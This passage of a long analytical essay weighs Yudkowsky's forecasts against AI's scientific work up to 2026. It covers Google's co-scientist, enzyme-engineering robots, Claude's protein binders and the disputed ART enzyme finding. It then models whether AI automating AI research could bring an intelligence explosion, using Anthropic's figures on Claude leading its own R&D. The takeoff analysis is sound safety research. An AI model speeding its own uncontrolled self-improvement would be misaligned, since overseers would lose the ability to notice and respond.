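AI reached silver-medal level in 2024, gold in 2025 and Millennium Problems in 2026. This order gives some support to the gradual view because weaker versions came first, but each preceded the next by only about a year.

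Witten has suggested a problem that could test depth better. The unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. He sees nothing like Balaban's work for an AI to build on, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". He said this before any machine had succeeded, so nobody could dismiss an early solution by claiming the problem had always looked easy. If AI keeps completing other people's programmes but makes no progress on this problem, the case that it lacks some ability will be stronger.

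## Can AI now make discoveries in the natural sciences?

Yudkowsky's 2021 forecasts were mostly about science, where a result usually has to be supported by experiment as well as argument. In the Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript, he did not expect to read a headline that GPT-4 or GPT-5 was producing "totally reasonable science papers that are actually correct".

He conceded that shallow systems might produce such papers within five years, but only as "an imaginable surprise". He thought that someone trying in 2014 to name the next big surprise in AI would have guessed self-driving cars instead of Go.

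### Which of these forecasts can be judged?

He was right about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It never became a source of sound, original papers. Later in 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected it to laboratory equipment, and it planned and ran two kinds of reaction, both standard ways of joining carbon atoms.

GPT-5 is harder to judge because it only partly fits Yudkowsky's description. He had in mind a model with GPT-3's design, more layers and more training, but OpenAI also trained the GPT-5 it released in August 2025 to reason at length before answering. His doubts were about right for the natural sciences, where scientists used GPT-5 to search the literature, check calculations and interpret data, but generally chose the problem and wrote the paper themselves.

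By late 2026, when the five years ended, AI had made proposals in the natural sciences that laboratory experiments supported, though people or purpose-built robots did the experiments. This is less than Yudkowsky's headline described but much more than GPT-3 could do. Whether it should have surprised him depends on whether the systems were still shallow.

Yudkowsky also expected AIs that could converse like people and run corporations to become good at science before long. People have had such conversations with AIs since 2022, but AIs have done less well at running businesses. The small shop that Anthropic let Claude run in its office in 2025 lost money. Because of this, and because Yudkowsky didn't say how soon skill at science would follow, nobody can score his forecast yet.

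### Finding known results and combining them

Whether AI can "do science" depends on which part of science is meant. Research draws on at least four abilities:

- finding results that someone has already obtained;
- combining known results into a proposal that nobody has made;
- choosing hypotheses, which means deciding which of many possible ideas deserve an experiment;
- forming new concepts, such as the gene or the chemical bond, that let people ask questions they could not ask before.

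Yudkowsky's steps for inventing nanotechnology mostly require the last two. A system with only the first two could still write many useful papers.

AI can make mistakes even when finding known results. Luebbert and her team asked several AI research agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database that virologists use to track outbreaks and design tests. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable data set. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when the team gave the agents a conventional program that fetches the data the same way every time, so their difficulty had little to do with deep thought.

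Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is the best-known example of combining results. Its agents, built on Google's Gemini model, propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it why certain pieces of mobile DNA occur in so many species of bacteria. The DNA travels in a virus-like shell, which needs a tail to get into a cell. The team had spent years finding the answer and had not yet published it. The shells take tails from several kinds of virus, and different tails let them enter different bacteria. Within two days, the AI produced five hypotheses and ranked this one first.

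Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. However, the system had received his team's 2023 paper, which described how this DNA steals tails from viruses. The researchers then thought the DNA could use only tails from viruses infecting the same cell. Penadés later said the system had put together pieces that had all been published already. It may have succeeded partly because it was not working from the team's assumption.

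The AI's answer has good support because the journal *Cell* published the team's experiments. But the researchers had done those experiments before they asked the AI, so its answer did not lead to the discovery. One of the AI's other four hypotheses was new to Penadés, and his team began to investigate it.

Gary Peltz's group at Stanford used the same system before doing its experiments. Peltz asked it for ways to treat liver scarring, and it suggested three kinds of target. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. An outside researcher objected that such drugs were already known to work against scarring. If so, the AI had found and combined results that were useful to Peltz but not very new.

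### Choosing what to test

*A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves enzymes with very little human help. The user supplies an enzyme's amino acid sequence and a measurable goal. A language model trained on proteins helps suggest changes to the sequence, and robots make and test the altered enzymes. The results train another model, which chooses what to test in the next round.

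CABBI (2025), a bioenergy research centre involved in the project, reports that in four weeks the system made one enzyme 16 times as active and another 26 times as active, after testing fewer than 500 versions of each, a tiny share of those possible. A protein of 200 amino acids, for example, has 3,800 versions that differ from the original in one place and about 7 million that differ in two.

The system therefore chooses well among hypotheses, but only hypotheses that a certain change will raise a certain number. People decided which enzymes to improve and what counted as an improvement. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a similar loop, in which an OpenAI model designed experiments for robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Such loops weaken Yudkowsky's argument about scarce examples, because they produce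 their own examples in the laboratory. But they depend on experiments that robots can repeat hundreds of times, and robots could not have repeated the experiments on diamond surfaces that often.

General language models can now also run much of a protein design project. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* is about minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a target, as many medicines do. Designing one used to take protein engineers months. Adaptyv Bio, one of two outside laboratories that tested Claude's designs, describes a general model planning the project while specialised programs design the proteins.

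eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40 per cent of one Claude model's designs for binding a protein called RBX1 worked, compared with 3.7 per cent of people's entries in an earlier contest. If each design succeeds or fails independently, a laboratory would have to test six of Claude's designs, or 80 of the contestants', for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works.

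The comparison probably favours Claude. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that Claude had access to the contest entries for four of the six targets, although Anthropic told it not to start from existing binders. The results also come from Anthropic and have not been peer reviewed, but the outside laboratories measured whether the proteins bound, so the basic finding doesn't depend only on the company's claims. Anthropic acknowledges that a binder is only the first step towards a drug.

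Anthropic also tested Claude on chemistry, by giving it raw files from instruments that measure what a sample contains. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that Claude worked out an undocumented file format and finished its analysis within 25 minutes. The contract laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement. A chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour for such an analysis, so most of the four days must have been spent on other things, and Claude mainly saved waiting time, at least for this sample.

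### The enzyme system that Claude found

The most ambitious claim so far is about an open-ended question. Anthropic announced the first result from a biology laboratory it had set up that spring in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026). CRISPR is a defence system in which bacteria store fragments of viral DNA between repeated sequences and use them to recognise the same viruses later. Biologists turned it into a tool for editing genes.

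Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting, undescribed reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates, then to 20. One agent noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats near an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, saw that they resembled CRISPR and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

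Anthropic named the system ART. Biologists already knew the enzyme, and Claude's contribution appears to have been spotting the series of repeats and a neighbouring gene for an unknown protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce a set of separate short RNAs. This suggests that ART might be programmable like CRISPR, but its function is unknown. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* quotes Amodei calling the finding "preliminary", and says that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

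Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had already made essentially the same finding. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which summarises New York Times reporting, he first saw the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but had not published the work. The group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found for itself.

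Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of papers about the enzymes to Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) says he had been sharing his team's research with the model. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not access those conversations.

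Mestre does not claim he can prove that his work reached the model. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he finds it more plausible that people gave the search more expert knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the six people who wrote the paper are senior molecular biologists. Its lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

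If Mestre is right about his group's work, ART is more likely to be real, because specialists independently thought the same pattern was worth years of study. But Claude would then deserve less credit for being first. Comparing the four years with the 21 hours is also not a fair measure of speed, because the Copenhagen group was doing more than looking for the repeats.

Other researchers could test Mestre's less favoured explanation, a leak, by giving the same instruction to a model from a company that never received his drafts. If that model also picked out ART, a leak would not be necessary to explain Claude's success. To judge how much Anthropic's biologists had shaped the instruction, outsiders would still need to see the complete prompts and any earlier searches that failed.

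### Has AI formed a new concept?

Claude chose which oddity to pursue, a wider choice than the enzyme-engineering system made. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort DNA by features researchers specified in advance, so they miss oddities outside those features. Claude read the DNA directly and noticed something nobody had told it to look for.

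But Claude recognised ART by its resemblance to CRISPR, which biologists already understood. The history of CRISPR gives a better idea of what forming a concept would involve. Japanese researchers noticed strange repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987. It took another 18 years for several groups to report that the sequences between such repeats matched viruses, which led to the idea that bacteria keep a record of past infections. An experiment confirmed this in 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. Claude's work on ART is equivalent to noticing the repeats in 1987, with the advantage of knowing about CRISPR.

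The cases compare as follows:

| Case | Who posed the question | Who did the experiments | Outside support | Most demanding ability shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's co-scientist and mobile DNA | Imperial College team | The same team, beforehand | Peer-reviewed paper | Combining known results |
| Enzyme engineering | University of Illinois team | Robots | Peer-reviewed paper | Choosing hypotheses for a fixed goal |
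| Claude's minibinders | Anthropic | Two outside laboratories | Laboratory tests, no peer review | Choosing hypotheses for a fixed goal |
| ART | Anthropic, in broad terms | Anthropic's scientists | Copenhagen group reports the same finding, no peer review | Choosing what to investigate |

None of the four formed a new concept. Three chose hypotheses, which Yudkowsky's list includes as "figuring out which questions you need to ask", but they did so in fields where people had already supplied the vocabulary and a great deal of data.

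AI is also poor at judging how new its ideas are. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's tests of a more recent Claude model, which teams used on difficult technical tasks. Of 32 participants in two of the exercises, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at helping with literature reviews and computation, but found that it cited papers with little real relevance and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

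In materials science, researchers in Berkeley reported in 2023 that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. A system that can't tell a new result from a familiar one will have trouble recognising when it needs a new concept, though the people working with it can do some of this for it.

### Machine-written papers and peer review

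Passing peer review can be weak evidence that AI can write real science papers. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three machine-written papers on machine learning to a workshop at a leading conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it, as agreed. However, such workshops accept well over half of submissions, and the paper credited a famous type of neural network to the wrong people, a mistake an expert should have caught.

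A better paper at a stricter conference would not have impressed Yudkowsky, given his low opinion of most human-written papers. In his conversation with Ngo, he tried to remember whether a computer had ever got nonsense accepted by a journal, and found that one had. In 2005, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a program that generated random computer science papers, and a conference accepted one. Publishers later removed more than 120 papers generated by the same program.

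He is right that acceptance alone is weak evidence, because reviewers usually read the paper and trust that the experiments happened as described. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared an automated reviewer of machine-written papers with reviewers who could also examine the materials behind them. Inspecting the materials exposed further failures, so the paper concluded that the automated reviewer's scores could not be trusted on their own. It also concluded that more computing power would not solve the main problems.

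A stricter standard would require that a result hold up when someone else tests it, that it be new, and that other scientists can build on it. The enzyme-engineering system and the minibinders do well on the first criterion, because a protein either binds or it doesn't. ART may do well on the last, but it will take years to find out. A rejected paper could also meet this standard, so applying it would help Yudkowsky's critics more than counting acceptances does.

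### If AI does science, must it be thinking deeply?

Yudkowsky said in advance that if an AI succeeded at science, it would probably no longer be shallow, because many pieces of shallow learning may have added up to something deep. This was a claim about what would happen in practice, and he accepted that a superintelligence could perhaps build a shallow scientist on purpose.

This reply makes a real prediction only if people can measure depth apart from scientific success. Yudkowsky's claim excludes only the possibility that AI does science without showing other signs of depth. If people infer depth from the science itself, that outcome can never occur, so no discovery, however mechanical, can count against him.

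Another sign is success on examples slightly outside the training data, the test he accepted in 2021. A deep thinker should also be able to move into an unfamiliar field without a huge number of new examples. He suggested a third sign when he asked why anything powerful enough to invent nanotechnology would not notice people or itself. Any chatbot can talk about people and about itself, but it could have learned to do that from human writing. It would be stronger evidence if a system took people and itself into account, without prompting, while working on something else.

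The strongest evidence against Yudkowsky would therefore be a system that made confirmed discoveries in several sciences over several years and still failed these tests, but nobody has that evidence. The ART case offers a little, because Yoon and colleagues traced the model's detection of the repeats to particular internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. Detecting the repeats looks like pattern detection that even a simple program could have done if someone had thought to run it, but deciding that they mattered is harder to classify.

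The agents also did a modest amount of thinking. They used about 210 million tokens, or about 210,000 thoughts at 1,000 tokens a thought, the rough conversion used earlier for the Navier–Stokes proof. That is roughly one thought for each enzyme they examined, and about 170 a minute, far fewer than the 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute that Yudkowsky imagined. Finkelstein described such agents as good at finding a needle in a haystack and at grunt work under expert direction, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by shallow.

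Yudkowsky could answer that finding a rare pattern in a large amount of data is not the kind of science he meant. That would be reasonable if he had been talking only about nanotechnology, but the surprise he described was about sound, correct science papers. The ART paper is quite close to that if it holds up and its account of Claude's role is accurate. A stronger answer is that expert biologists supplied the deep thinking by choosing where to look and deciding what the pattern might mean. But that would still mean that teams of people and narrow AI can do original science, as Ngo expected.

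He could also say that Claude is already deep but, as with mathematics, that would undercut Ngo's reason for expecting a long wait.

The claim can be refuted only if someone says in advance what a deep system could do that a shallow one could not. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This is a good test of concept formation because the model could not have read the answer. But far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from.

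The unknown function of ART is a more practical test, since nobody seems to have published the answer. Claude could write down its best explanation, and the experiment that would refute it, before the laboratory work begins. If ART turns out to be another defence against viruses, a correct guess would show little, because many neighbouring systems are defences too. A correct guess would be much more impressive if ART did something biologists have no name for.

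## Could AI that does AI research bring a jump anyway?

A takeoff could be sharp even if general intelligence has no threshold. AI companies already use AI to write code, run experiments and predict which ideas will work, and they use the results to build the next AI. In this loop, known as research feedback, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The process could become very fast even when each improvement is small.

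Present AI is also better suited to AI research than to nanotechnology, because many AI experiments have a clear score, such as how well a model performs for a given amount of computation. AI could therefore help a great deal using only the abilities it has already shown in mathematics and enzyme engineering.

### Scaling came first

Yudkowsky relied heavily on this loop in his 2008 debate with Hanson. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, he conceded that he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest answer to Hanson, and had overlooked "rapid scaling and generalization in a more boring way". Developers had made AI far more capable by giving it more computing power, before it could do much to improve itself.

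Yudkowsky did not think this refuted his argument about self-improvement. He said he had always meant it to explain how general AI would go much further once it was good enough, not how AI would first reach human generality. Ngo replied that the argument had relied on an unstated premise that nothing else would make it less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed.

If the concession is right and scaling alone can produce very useful AI, the feedback loop of AI improving AI research starts in a world that already has such AI, as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky said in another discussion that it had become more plausible for AI to spend a while at interesting levels below superintelligence.

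### A simple model of the loop

Economists often describe research with a formula in which a technology's growth rate depends on how much effort goes into it and how far it has already come. For AI, the formula is:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is AI's capability, which researchers usually measure by how efficiently it uses computing power. *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The number λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because the researchers duplicate each other's work. The number β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same effort halves each time *A* doubles.

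Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. When AI becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate then varies as *A* to the power λ − β. If the first doubling of *A* takes a year, the next nine go like this:

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
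|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.76 times | 1 month | 3.9 years |
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 3.5 years | 20 years |

A small change in β can therefore decide whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down. Harder invention may favour a jump at a threshold, but it weakens a jump driven by AI research if it means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

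Hard research may not mean a high β. If every idea in AI took ten times as much work, *c* would be smaller and every doubling would take longer, but the ratio of each doubling time to the one before would stay the same. Only a steeper rise in difficulty increases β. The trouble Moriarty's team had with diamond is almost no evidence of how steeply difficulty rises in AI research.

Even if λ − β is negative, AI taking over the research could bring a burst of progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI could run enough AI to do the work of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million allowing for error, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 an AI uses on a task that takes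 a researcher a day. They assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

Suppose effort rises a thousandfold overnight and λ is 0.5, so progress becomes 32 times faster. If β is 0.7, ten doublings that would have taken ten years at the old pace take about eight months, even though each takes longer than the last. If β is 1.5, the first five doublings take a year, and by then progress has slowed to the old pace. The burst would be less sudden if AI took over the research gradually.

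### Estimates of the two numbers

Ideas get harder to find in most fields where economists have looked. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research had become less productive in agriculture and medicine.

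This alone doesn't rule out an explosion. Over about four decades, chip density doubled some 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times. If research effort had doubled whenever chip density did, progress would have accelerated. But in the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so a similar loop would have faded. Chan and colleagues also note that Bloom's team measured spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, so extra researchers alone would probably achieve less.

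Researchers often summarise this balance as *r*, which is λ divided by β. It is roughly the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Tadepalli compares his own estimate with those of other researchers:

| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
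| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, a second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several measures of AI efficiency combined (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes a fading loop.

Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, average estimates from three fields of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of training efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the last. Better software now doubles that efficiency about every 4.5 months. From there, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

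A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If *r* stays the same but λ is 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimate of *r* may also be too high. Computing power was growing quickly in the years it covers, so some of the improvement that researchers credited to better software may have depended on bigger computers. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including those would raise *r*.

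### More copies or better researchers?

In the simple model, enough weak researchers are equal to a strong one. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same problem arises with Yudkowsky's missing block, since a million copies of an AI that can't do a necessary step still can't do it.

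Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone spread a fixed stock of computers over more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

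His central estimates put both capability and efficiency above 1, the minimum for an explosion. Capability is well above it at 3.45, but efficiency is only just above it at 1.07. When he varied the inputs across the published evidence, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, because the data are too poor.

Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency improves. One paper found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a science test falls about 3.2-fold a year. Another rebuilt older AI designs and found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 appear only with large amounts of computing power. The gains that did not depend on scale came to only about 2.6-fold over the whole period. Put into Tadepalli's formula on their own, these figures give values of about 1.4, which implies an explosion,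 and 0.1, which implies that the loop fades quickly.

His estimate of capability, the condition that looks safest, is less reliable than it seems. He measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that each doubling of this length automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. He therefore treats the hardest research as if it differed from other research only in length. If founding a new approach takes a kind of thought that AI lacks, AI could complete longer and longer tasks for years while people still did that work, and the condition would fail.

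### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether more researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. Their answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If small experiments remain informative, extra researchers can find ways to use the same computers better, but otherwise they soon run out of computing power for their experiments.

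Better software may not remove this limit. Suppose a useful experiment has to be 1 per cent of the size of the largest model, and a company uses as much computing power on experiments as on that model. It can run 100 experiments. If a new algorithm makes training twice as efficient, an experiment of the old size needs half as much computing power. But the largest model is now effectively twice as big, so the experiments have to be twice as big too. The company can still run only 100, however many AI researchers it has.

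Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed on whether experiments with small models can show how large ones will behave. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better AI might extend such predictions. But some ideas work well in small models and fail in large ones. AI companies mostly don't publish how much they spend on each kind of experiment. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so his 49 per cent figure does not account for the limit they impose.

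### How short can the loop get?

In the simple model, AI improves continuously, and if λ is greater than β its capability becomes infinite in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this depends on ignoring the time each round of improvement takes. Someone has to train an improved AI before it can start improving the next one. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many can happen by any given date, so capability can't become infinite by then, however much each round adds.

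The time needed to train a model could limit how quickly AI improves itself. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the tenth doubling takes about 12 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. If AI could improve only through new three-month training runs, each run would have to make it more than 200 times as good to keep that pace. Developers can also improve a model between runs, and more efficient training could shorten the runs, but nobody knows how much either would help.

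Ord thinks AI progress would probably speed up as AI took over the research and each round of improvement took less time, then settle at a high but steady rate, and finally slow as AI approached some limit. This would still be a sharp takeoff by most standards. If AI improved ten times faster than before for two years, it would make as much progress as it would have made in 20 years at the old rate, without its growth ever heading towards infinity.

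He also points out that most models describe an explosion in efficiency, which need not be an explosion in intelligence. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might fail at work that nobody can grade automatically. The result could be a vast supply of cheap AI programmers and mathematicians that still could not work out which questions to ask in a new science. That would be a very large jump in narrow AI, but people might still have to supply the concepts for nanotechnology.

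But such a workforce could shorten the wait for general AI. If researchers have a 5 per cent chance each year of finding a missing idea, and AI lets them search ten times as fast, the chance rises to about 40 per cent a year. This works only if researchers are held back by how fast they can test ideas, rather than by the difficulty of thinking of the right one.

### What companies have measured

The models mostly describe what would happen if AI did all or nearly all the research, and AI has not reached that point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of a system that could develop its own successor, "We are not there yet". According to later figures from Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. "Led" means that Claude did the work with only high-level supervision.

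To calculate the 26 per cent figure, Anthropic divided its work into 378 categories, weighted them by the time staff spent on each and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated them. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Even if the figure is right, handing over 26 per cent of the work would make research at most 1.35 times faster, assuming people did the rest at their usual pace.

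Anthropic also reports finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. One reason may be that people still check much of the work. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's approved code, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck.

How much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress is disputed. Anthropic put the productivity gain from its Mythos model at about four times, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from a non-profit that works on AI safety, argues that about five times would be enough, and suggests that a model by the AI Futures Project implies about eight. If progress depends on the speed of labour raised to a fixed power,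 these views imply:

| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Implied power | Progress if labour were 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 0.43 | 7.3 times faster |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 0.33 | 4.6 times faster |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 0.19 | 2.4 times faster |

All three powers are far below the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues used. They apply when staff work faster but have no more computers to share, whereas the historical estimates come from years when companies were adding both staff and computers. If *r* were still 1.39 but λ were only 0.43, progress would take about four years to become ten times faster. That is still a fast takeoff, but it would leave far more time to notice the acceleration and respond.

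*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, examines how close companies are to an acceleration that could continue without more people or computers. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them say they want to know whether to expect AI's already rapid progress to speed up. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper shows that productivity gains had not reached the level needed for such an acceleration by July 2026, though newer systems were probably getting close.

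AI also still fails at parts of AI research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Almost all the evidence comes from AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes this evidence as patchy and voluntary, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. The companies have reason to exaggerate their progress, which attracts investors, but also to play it down, which may keep regulators away.

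### A smooth rise in AI research, a jump elsewhere

Research feedback could also make takeoff gradual in AI research and sudden in other fields. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that companies trying to win the AI race constantly push to automate AI research, so they are unlikely to have left easy gains there. Until AI research stops speeding up, they have less reason to work on unrelated abilities, except to raise or earn money. Christiano's rule about crowded fields implies the same pattern.

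AI companies only partly neglect work outside AI research. They earn most of their revenue by selling AI for other work, OpenAI has put a lot of computing power into mathematics, and Anthropic has a biology lab. But very few people are trying to automate mechanosynthesis. If a company spent two years using AI to improve AI and then applied the result to nanotechnology, AI's ability in that field could rise by decades' worth of progress in a few weeks, even if every step in AI research had been gradual. Developing the new machines would still take time, because it would require experiments.
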